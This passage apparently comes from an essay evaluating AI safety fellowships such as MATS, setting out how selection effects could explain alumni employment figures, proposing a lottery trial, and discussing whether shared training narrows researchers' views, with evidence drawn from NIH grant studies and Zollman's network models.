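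MATS also asked alumni what difference the programme had made, and Ryan Kidd of MATS quotes their answers in a discussion under *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. Ten per cent said it had sped up publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. Another 78 per cent, a separate result from the identical employment figure, said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, so it would help to know how many chose each word.

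MATS says that about 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent of alumni have co-founded organisations. One founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says his organisation, Apollo Research, would not exist without MATS. Another, Jesse Hoogland, thinks his organisation's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Founders know in detail how their organisations began, so their testimony is more useful than a checkbox answer in a survey. But they are guessing about what would have happened without MATS, and MATS has good reason to quote the ones who credit it.

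Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, looked for better evidence in 17 training programmes. She found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Some of the most impressive figures appeared only in advertising. For example, LASR Labs claimed in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but had published no report to support this.

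Of the 17, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In an appeal for donations, the camp reported a preliminary estimate by the assessor, Arb Research, that it creates one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. A normal round costs just under $2,000 per participant, so this would mean that between 1 in 15 and 1 in 6 participants became new researchers.

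That claim is much more modest than an 80 per cent employment rate, but it may still be too generous. Arb itself warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who may not have needed it to become researchers. If half of the new researchers would have entered the field anyway, the cost of each additional one doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000.

Kidd suggests that the camp commissioned the assessment because it had trouble raising money, whereas richer programmes had little incentive to do the same. He says that the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. It has not published the results, so outsiders can't check whether its methods deal with selection any better.

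### How selection alone could produce an 80 per cent rate

Fellowships choose from many applicants. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to figures Kidd gave in a discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship* gives acceptance rates of between 1 and 5 per cent for many AI safety programmes. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs in 2026, puts the rate below 3 per cent for many research fellowships. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from such programmes that year.

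Suppose 2,000 people apply for 60 places on a fellowship that has no effect on their careers. A hundred are already committed to AI safety and have done some work in it, and 85 per cent of this group will find a job in the field with or without the fellowship. Only 10 per cent of the other 1,900 will. The organisers are good at spotting commitment, so they admit 56 from the first group and 4 from the second. Two years later, about 48 of the 60 fellows (80 per cent) work in AI safety.

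Comparing the fellows with everyone the fellowship rejected would be even more misleading. About 12 per cent of the rejected applicants would have found jobs in the field, so a programme that had no effect would appear to have raised the rate by 68 percentage points.

The example shows only that an 80 per cent employment rate is compatible with MATS having no effect. Thomas-Walters sees a sign of selection elsewhere in the alumni survey, where 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people that keen would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway. But they might have been willing to work unpaid because they expected to learn a lot, and the other 70 per cent did not say they would have done so.

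Selection could more easily explain where alumni work than how good they are. An application usually shows whether someone has taken a course or done a project in AI safety, but it shows much less about how far they will develop as a researcher. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers had seemed at first and how they seemed later. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. Of the two people who turned out strongest, one had at first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

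A fellowship may not increase the amount of research done, even if it brings in someone who would never have entered the field without it. If she takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have had, the fellowship has only changed who does the work. This is more likely when the number of applicants grows faster than the number of jobs. Kidd estimates that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grows 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would grow almost sixfold over three years, while the number of researchers would roughly double.

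To find out how often this happens, Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, what they would have done if that person had not applied and who the other finalists were.

### Scientists who narrowly won or lost

Studies in other sciences have accounted for selection by comparing applicants close to a cut-off. Suppose a funder scores applications out of 100 and supports those above 70. People who scored 71 and 69 were probably about equally good, so if their careers later differ, the award is a likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, fails if officials often overrule the scores, because the two groups may then differ in ways the scores do not show.

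The closest parallel to a research fellowship is the postdoctoral training grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) analyses all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000. It finds that winning one led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 per cent.

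In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, the same economists found that the NIH's standard research grants, worth roughly $1.7 million each, also led to only about one more publication, an increase of about 7 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If so, they compared an NIH grant with the next best source of funding, and the benefit of a grant over no funding may be far larger.

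The same could happen with fellowships, since applicants MATS rejects may join another programme. Kidd thinks the realistic alternative to MATS is for junior researchers to get a grant, move to a city with many researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. If a study compared fellows with rejected applicants, the rejected applicants' results would reflect whatever they learned in these ways.

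Two other studies of young scientists disagree about whether awards help. NBER's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018) reports that NIH fellowships increased the number of postdoctoral researchers who later won an NIH grant. But *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian medical researchers who won grants did not increase their output more than rejected applicants did. The Russian data, combined with results from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, showed a small benefit, but the paper attributes it to winners who were already publishing a lot and would have kept improving without the money.

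*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won an NIH research grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had similar records beforehand. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, winners and losers published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1 per cent of the losers' papers were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers.

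A near miss also raised the chance of leaving the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points, so the losers who remained may have been the better ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, which made the remaining winners look as good as possible. The losers still did better. Wang and colleagues conclude that failure may have taught the losers something or strengthened their resolve.

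The effect is less certain than it first looks because the main comparison counts every paper separately, although papers by the same scientist tend to do well or badly together. The estimate that makes full use of the cut-off was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.041).

Any benefit to those who stay also has to be weighed against the loss of those who leave. Suppose 90 of every 100 winners stay, compared with 78 of every 100 losers, and everyone who stays publishes ten papers. At the rates in the study, the winners would produce about 120 highly cited papers and the losers about 126. By this measure, the rejections don't reduce the number of highly cited papers, though some of the rejected scientists lose their careers in science.

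The NIH results are compatible, since Jacob and Lefgren found that awards slightly increase the number of papers, while Wang and colleagues found that losing may improve the papers of people who persist. Neither result transfers easily to existential risk. Applicants for large NIH grants had years of training, and those who were rejected could usually go back to work and revise their proposals. Someone who wants to study engineered pandemics may have no laboratory, colleagues or salary to go back to, so she might be more likely to give up after a rejection and less likely to learn from it. The NIH awards were also mostly money, whereas most fellowships now offer a mentor as well.

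A study of new companies comes closer to separating the effect of a programme from the effect of selection. Juanita González-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee (2018) examined Start-Up Chile, which gave all its participants money and office space and also trained and coached some of them. They compared companies on either side of the cut-offs for admission and for coaching, and found no sign that money and office space alone improved a company's performance. Companies that also received the training and coaching did better.

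### Skill, contacts and credentials

A fellowship can help someone's career without making her a better researcher. Suppose Nadia and Tom are equally good at studying how soot rises from burning cities, but only Nadia gets a fellowship, and an employer later hires her instead of him. If the fellowship only added a line to her CV, the field has gained little except the time the employer saved in choosing. If it introduced her to someone she starts an organisation with, Tom may get a job too. If it taught her to choose better questions, the research improves even though the number of jobs stays the same. The fellowship's employment rate would be the same in all three cases.

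Credentials and confidence can have large effects on a career by themselves. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) compared Dutch scientists who had narrowly won or lost an early-career grant and whom reviewers had scored almost identically. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the losers, partly because the losers applied for less.

To measure skill separately, an evaluator would need work that graders can judge without knowing who did it. Former fellows and narrowly rejected applicants could look for a planted mistake in the same study, or write two pages on how they would investigate the same question. MATS participants have rated their own gains in research taste, as the previous section described, but those who enjoyed the programme may overestimate how much they learned.

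A single survey can easily miss the benefit of starting sooner. Kidd says that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, including people who would have entered the field anyway. If a fellow starts work six months after applying and would otherwise have started after 18, a survey two years later would show her in the field either way and miss the extra year of work. An evaluation should therefore record when people started as well as whether they did.

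It should also record who went to work on something harmful. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* had helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant he saw change most clearly arrived uninterested in AI safety and left intending to work on it, but a few months later joined OpenAI to make AI systems more capable. He still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, but if they had been judged by how many participants changed careers, this case would have been counted as a success.

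### Does MATS choose technical skill over judgement?

The same discussion contains a dispute about whom MATS now selects. Kidd had written that its standards had risen with every programme for four years. A critic replied that the quality of the typical participant had obviously fallen, and claimed that by the end of the programme half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

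Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate and to improvements in mentors' ratings, programming scores and the jobs participants got afterwards. The critic thought a low acceptance rate might be part of the problem, because when a programme becomes prestigious, more people learn to look like good candidates and its tests become worse at identifying the qualities it wanted to find. Mentors' ratings might have risen because MATS had brought in more mentors who care mainly about machine-learning skill. The critic suggested looking at how each mentor's ratings had changed over time, which would show whether the applicants had improved or the mentors had changed.

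Kidd largely agreed about the mentors, saying that more of them now value the ability to carry out research above knowledge of AI safety strategy. He called this a feature of the programme rather than a fault. He added that many of the technical mentors his critic admires think people can learn strategy and taste on the job. He rejected the claim that half of participants could not explain the risk.

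Someone who had taken part in two programmes, several cohorts apart, guessed that quality had slipped slightly. He remembered fewer outstanding people in the later cohort, but also fewer very weak ones. Most of the later participants were very concerned about existential risk, although some seemed never to have thought much about it. Another reader suggested that such a change happened because programmes could recruit their first cohorts from people who had cared about AI safety for years, but had to look elsewhere once those people had taken part.

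Fellows also have their own reasons to prefer work that shows technical skill. One mentor said that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, a finished, easily understood project does more for the fellows' careers. For his latest group, he chose people who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole programme.

Another critic complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors working on what he considered the real problems. Kidd answered that this referred to two people, and that he had offered to help both hire. He said the decision had been hard and had drawn on the mentor selection committee's views. The critic later called MATS the best-run organisation he had encountered, and said his real disagreement was with most of the field about which research matters.

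Both sides may be right about the facts they emphasise. If MATS admits more Iterators and fewer Connectors, its programming scores and employment rate could rise while the average fellow's grasp of strategy falls. Nobody in the exchange offered a measure of strategic judgement that would show whether this has happened. An unsigned and apparently machine-generated analysis of MATS admissions, dated May 2026, reports that programming scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. That finding needs checking before it can count as evidence.

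### A lottery for the last places

Thomas-Walters proposes starting with records the programmes already hold. They could compare past applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, using public profiles instead of a survey to find out who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Since a single cohort has few people near the cut-off, several programmes would need to pool their data. They would also need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores.

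Some of the scores may not be good enough for this comparison. One reader with experience of technical hiring warned that panel members can use the same label for different qualities without noticing. An organiser from ML4Good, which runs introductory AI safety courses, said that some programmes have no fixed number of places and admit everyone who meets their standard. Applicants on either side of the cut-off in those programmes may still be very similar, but there is less reason to treat the cut-off as arbitrary.

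A lottery would avoid these problems, because chance would decide who got in. Kidd objects that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, so MATS can't make them accept people they don't want. He also thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away, and that choosing even slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. But the lottery could be limited to people the mentor wants. Each mentor could choose most of her fellows as usual, then name two people she would be equally happy to have for the last place, and the programme could toss a coin to decide between them.

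With 40 mentors, this would give 40 winners and 40 losers, which is too few. Suppose the fellowship raises the share of people who find work in the field within 18 months from 50 to 65 per cent. With groups of 40, a gap that large would quite often arise by chance. The trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. MATS would have to hold the lottery in more than four programmes, or several fellowships would have to hold it together.

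Some of the losers would join other fellowships, and the organisers should keep them in the comparison, because excluding them would remove many of the most determined people. The trial would then measure how much one fellowship helps beyond the alternatives open to a rejected applicant. That would help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, but it would probably underestimate how much fellowships help people who have no alternative.

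The lottery would also reveal little about the strongest applicants, because they would never enter it. The ML4Good organiser said that its courses exist mainly for the best three people in a group of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Testing that claim would require a lottery that sometimes turned away the best candidates, which few mentors would accept.

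Readers disagreed about whether even a limited lottery is fair. One suggested explaining the rules beforehand and giving the losers a certificate saying they had qualified but not won a place. The certificate would also make the results easier to interpret. If employers took it seriously, the losers would have part of the credential without the training, and any remaining difference between the two groups would be due more to what the winners had learned and whom they had met.

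The trial should measure more than employment in AI safety. Its organisers could record the date of each person's first research job on any existential risk, and ask everyone to complete the same research exercise a year later. Each exercise should have several graders, because experienced researchers rarely agree about the quality of proposals, and the graders should not know who had won a place. One reader with a background in global health thought the follow-up might need to last three to five years.

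He also worried that a programme's organisers could analyse their records in private and publish the results only if they liked them. To prevent this, the organisers could publish their measures and method of analysis before the draw, and have someone outside the programme collect the results.

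## Does training together make researchers think alike?

A fellowship could make every participant a better researcher and still weaken the field, if they all finish it with the same assumptions. A newcomer to AI safety may take an introductory course, join a fellowship whose mentors have read the same material, and then apply to one of a few large funders. If her instructors, mentors and funders have all overlooked the same thing, she is unlikely to hear about it.

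Agreement is useful on settled questions. Everyone who studies nuclear winter, for example, should accept that rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. But agreement does harm when it stops people from trying an approach that would have worked.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that an outlook it calls the techno-utopian approach has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. People who hold this outlook believe that technology could let humans become something better (transhumanism), that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing (total utilitarianism), and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now (strong longtermism).

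These values matter for research because they affect which dangers people study and which remedies they consider. Bostrom has said that it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity never reached technological maturity. By that standard, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered one. Someone who accepts this has a reason not to recommend banning a dangerous technology. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord considers AI the largest risk and recommends research on making it safe, but does not recommend delaying or stopping its development.

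Cremer and Kemp also argue that a varied group would reason better. They rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field should recruit people with different values and beliefs, study extinction separately from the ethics of which future is best, and put its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

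Hong and Page's result is less helpful here than it seems, because the problem-solvers in their model can all recognise a better solution once one of them finds it. A more varied group would probably think of more ways in which civilisation could collapse, but it would still have to decide which ones to take seriously. The case for citizens' assemblies doesn't depend on this result, because even if a narrow group estimated the risks perfectly, other people might reasonably want a say in which risks to take.

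### Currie's case for a wider search

The philosopher Adrian Currie reaches a similar conclusion without criticising anyone's values. He distinguishes cold searches, in which researchers check answers close to those that already look promising, from hot searches, in which they jump to distant ones. He argues that existential risk research needs hot searches but that scientific careers reward cold ones.

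He wants hot searches partly because precedents are lacking. The systems involved also affect one another. An extreme solar flare, for example, could disable satellites and damage the ozone layer, and the effects on trade, health and politics would combine in ways that are hard to study separately. Researchers may not even know which dangers to look for. When they know so little about where the good answers are, staying close to familiar ones is risky.

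In his chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, Currie explains why scientists search cautiously anyway. Their peers decide who gets jobs and grants, and grant applicants usually have to promise results in advance. The head of a large laboratory who tries something strange risks her staff's careers as well as her own. Students also pick up unspoken ideas about which questions are respectable.

Currie's example of a narrow search comes from palaeontology. For over a century, researchers divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups and assigned early fossils to one or the other. In 2017 Matthew Baron and colleagues reanalysed the evidence and drew a different family tree. Critics' own analysis produced the old tree, but with such weak support that the question is open again.

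A group of cautious researchers can still consider a wide range of answers if its members start from very different ideas, as ten people from ten traditions may. If all ten took the same course, they may all check the same few answers.

Currie's account of careers concerns science in general, and he doesn't measure how cautious existential risk researchers are. Private donors pay for much of their work and can support odd projects without asking a panel of peers, which may weaken some of the pressures he describes. But a researcher turned down by one large donor has few others to ask. Currie leaves remedies to later work, though he mentions grants reserved for exploratory research and journals that publish any methodologically sound result.

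### How sharing results can mislead a group

In 1954 E. D. Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, probably because his stain was unsuitable for showing them. Most researchers then dropped the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

Zollman (2009) uses the ulcer case to introduce a model of how a community can settle on the worse of two theories. Zollman had already studied a simpler version in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007). That version works as follows with ten doctors and two drugs.

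1. All the doctors know that the old drug cures 50 per cent of patients. The new drug cures 50.1 per cent, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. She prescribes it if her confidence is above 50 per cent, and otherwise prescribes the old one.
3. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients.
4. Each doctor looks at her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with. She adjusts her confidence using Bayes's rule, which gives the right size of adjustment for a given piece of evidence.
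5. The doctors repeat the process. If they have all gone back to the old drug, nobody collects any more data on the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

Zollman compared groups in which every doctor sees everyone's results with groups arranged in a circle, where each doctor sees only her own results and her two neighbours'. Doctors in the circles took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

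A fully connected group can give up on the better drug after one unlucky run of results. Suppose its most hopeful member starts 80 per cent sure (odds of 4 to 1) that the new drug is better. Because everyone sees the same results, the whole group gives up once those results favour the lower cure rate by more than 4 to 1. If the new drug is in fact better, the chance that bad luck ever produces results that misleading is at most one in four. In a circle, the doctors see different results, so one unlucky run is less likely to persuade all of them at once.

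### How narrow are the conditions?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten doctors treating 1,000 patients each, the circle's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug cured 51 per cent of patients, and vanished when it cured 52.5 per cent.

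Larger groups also gained little from limiting contact. With 100 doctors and the original cure rates, the fully connected group chose the better drug 99.12 per cent of the time and the circle 100 per cent. But the circle needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting contact helps only when there are few researchers, each batch of data is small, and the theories are hard to tell apart. Even then, they see better remedies than ignoring good data. Some researchers could keep testing a theory that looks weaker, or the community could demand more evidence before dropping one.

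Existential risk research arguably meets all of these conditions. However, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that such simple models match real communities only loosely. The doctors in the model also get results, whereas people estimating the chance of extinction mostly have only opinions to share. The model is therefore a worse picture of those people than of several teams testing a method for finding deception in AI systems, which it describes reasonably well.

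The simulations also give researchers random starting beliefs, which shared training could change. By the calculation above, a fully connected group of ten would wrongly abandon the new drug at most about 11 per cent of the time, because one of them usually starts out very hopeful about it. If a course left all ten 60 per cent sure that the new drug was better, they would abandon it about half the time, and if it left them all 40 per cent sure, none would ever try it.

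Rosenstock and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to this problem, because it concerns how researchers communicate, not what they believe at the start. They agree with Zollman that a community needs a period of varied opinion, and they say this holds in all the models they discuss. In Zollman's later model, either limited information or strong starting beliefs can preserve that variety, but both together can keep the group from ever agreeing on the truth.

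### Should newcomers form their own views?

If everyone's starting beliefs come from the same few experts, one remedy is to ask newcomers to form inside views. AI safety researchers disagree about how early newcomers should try.

Some think a newcomer should build an inside view before choosing a project. They accept that deferring to experts may be the best way to reach true conclusions, but think it a poor way to choose a project. Suppose Priya asks a pandemic expert which topic matters most, and the expert says clean indoor air. Priya spends a year testing cheap filters for homes. But the expert didn't mention that she was thinking of control rooms at power stations and waterworks, or that she fears a pandemic could kill more people by stopping those services than through infection.

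Priya might achieve more on a topic she understands, even if she accepts that the expert's topic is more important. Suppose success on clean air would be twice as valuable as success on grain storage, but she has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding on clean air and a 20 per cent chance on grain storage. Working on grain storage is then worth five times as much. If the expert offers to mentor her, clean air may become the better choice, because the expert can explain what she meant.

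Others think that inside views mostly grow out of doing research. Even people with a detailed model of when advanced AI will arrive may take the data on computer hardware from someone else. A newcomer who believes she needs her own answer to every large question may become too anxious to start. One researcher guessed that perhaps 40 per cent of people who try to build inside views have problems like this. People on this side of the debate usually advise newcomers to start with a mentor and form a view about one speciality.

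Working in a speciality mainly teaches a person about that speciality, not whether research in it would prevent a catastrophe. One experienced researcher reports forming a view on that question through months of reading and thinking, with little help from projects. Another would find that exhausting and learned more by working among people with different research agendas.

The two sides disagreed partly because they had different people in mind. Both accept that someone who leads research needs an inside view, whereas people in policy or operations can manage with a less detailed one.

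Pressing newcomers to form their own views can also hide how much they depend on one another. If fifty students read the same four papers and their teacher tells them to think for themselves, many will reach the papers' conclusion and report it as their own. A funder who consults them will seem to get fifty independent opinions. But if the correlation between any two students' errors is 0.5, the average of all fifty opinions is only about as accurate as the average of two opinions whose errors are unrelated. A student who admits that she is deferring does less harm, because the funder knows not to count her opinion separately.

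A colleague can find out how much of a researcher's view is her own by asking her to break its main claim into smaller claims, and to keep breaking those down until she reaches one she takes on trust. A student who has only memorised a conclusion will reach that point almost immediately.

People can also defer to others about what is true and still work on different things. *The Mix Matters* uses a model based on Zollman's to examine researchers who move their beliefs towards those of colleagues who disagree. In the model, this harmed their inquiry only when they also concentrated on whichever hypothesis already looked most likely. Priya could likewise accept an expert's estimate of a danger and still test an idea the expert doubts, which might save some of the good ideas that Szegedy thinks mentors reject.

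### What shared training prevents

Newcomers with no shared training would often repeat old mistakes. Shimi thought that even Refine should have begun with an overview of existing research. Currie also accepts that shared training makes communication easier and gives researchers a common purpose.

Shared knowledge can even widen a search. Suppose a problem has 20 possible approaches, and earlier researchers have shown that 12 fail. Ten newcomers each choose one without consulting the others.

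| What the newcomers learned | How they choose | Average number of the 8 live approaches that somebody tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At random from all 20 | 3.2 |
| Which 12 approaches failed | At random from the other 8 | 5.9 |
| Which 12 failed, and which 3 of the rest their teachers prefer | At random from those 3 | 2.9 |

Teaching people what has failed nearly doubles the number of live approaches they try, but teaching them which approaches to prefer more than cancels the gain. The group taught what to prefer may still do best if the teachers' preferences are good, since more people will work on each favoured approach. But experienced researchers often disagree about proposals, so a teacher's preferences may depend a lot on chance.

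The calculation also assumes that the 12 failures are real. In 1960, a well-taught medical student would have learned that Palmer had looked for bacteria and found none. That would have saved her from repeating his study but discouraged her from testing a correct theory. A course can reduce this danger by explaining how each approach failed. A student who knew which stain Palmer had used could have asked whether another stain would give a different result.

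Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to have common training. They ask the field to learn from disaster research and climate science, where people study how a hazard interacts with a society's weaknesses and its attempts to respond. Adding this material to a course would give participants more shared background and show them that researchers in other fields define the problem differently.

### What evidence of uniformity exists?

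Cremer and Kemp use citation counts to support their claim that one approach dominates. In May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, about 44 times as many as the 24 for a 2018 paper that proposed another way of thinking about existential risk. But Bostrom's papers had been available for longer, and per paper per year they had received about five times as many. People also cite papers they disagree with, as Cremer and Kemp do when they criticise Bostrom.

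Cremer and Kemp's figures on funding show how much the field depends on a few donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, some of it not existential, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Depending on so few donors could discourage dissent, but the totals don't show what the recipients believe. Cremer and Kemp worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER when they wrote their criticism, and the institute had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy. But one published criticism doesn't show how many others people kept to themselves.

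Cremer and Kemp also describe the field as homogeneous, to varying degrees, in class, ideology, nationality and professional background, among other things. They give no figures for this among existential risk researchers, but they cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 per cent of respondents were men. One researcher with a background in public health, who had worked on catastrophic risks for five or six years, was surprised to hear that the techno-utopian approach was standard and had never felt drawn to it.

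Evidence from training programmes and forecasting is mixed. Refine's applicants resembled one another, and interpretability dominated one MATS programme. But the raters in Anthropic's study barely agreed about proposals, even though they came from only two organisations, and the 2022 tournament's forecasters still disagreed after months of debate. People in the field may therefore share a background and choice of topics but disagree about much else.

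None of this shows that training made anyone think alike, because people with similar interests may choose the same programme.

Organisers could test a course's effect by asking participants and people on the waiting list to answer factual questions and rank ten research directions, both before and after the course. If participants have learned something, their factual answers should become more alike. If their rankings also become much more alike, and those of the waiting list don't, the course has probably narrowed their views about what to work on. Good reasons may have persuaded them, so the organisers should also ask each person for the best argument against their first choice.
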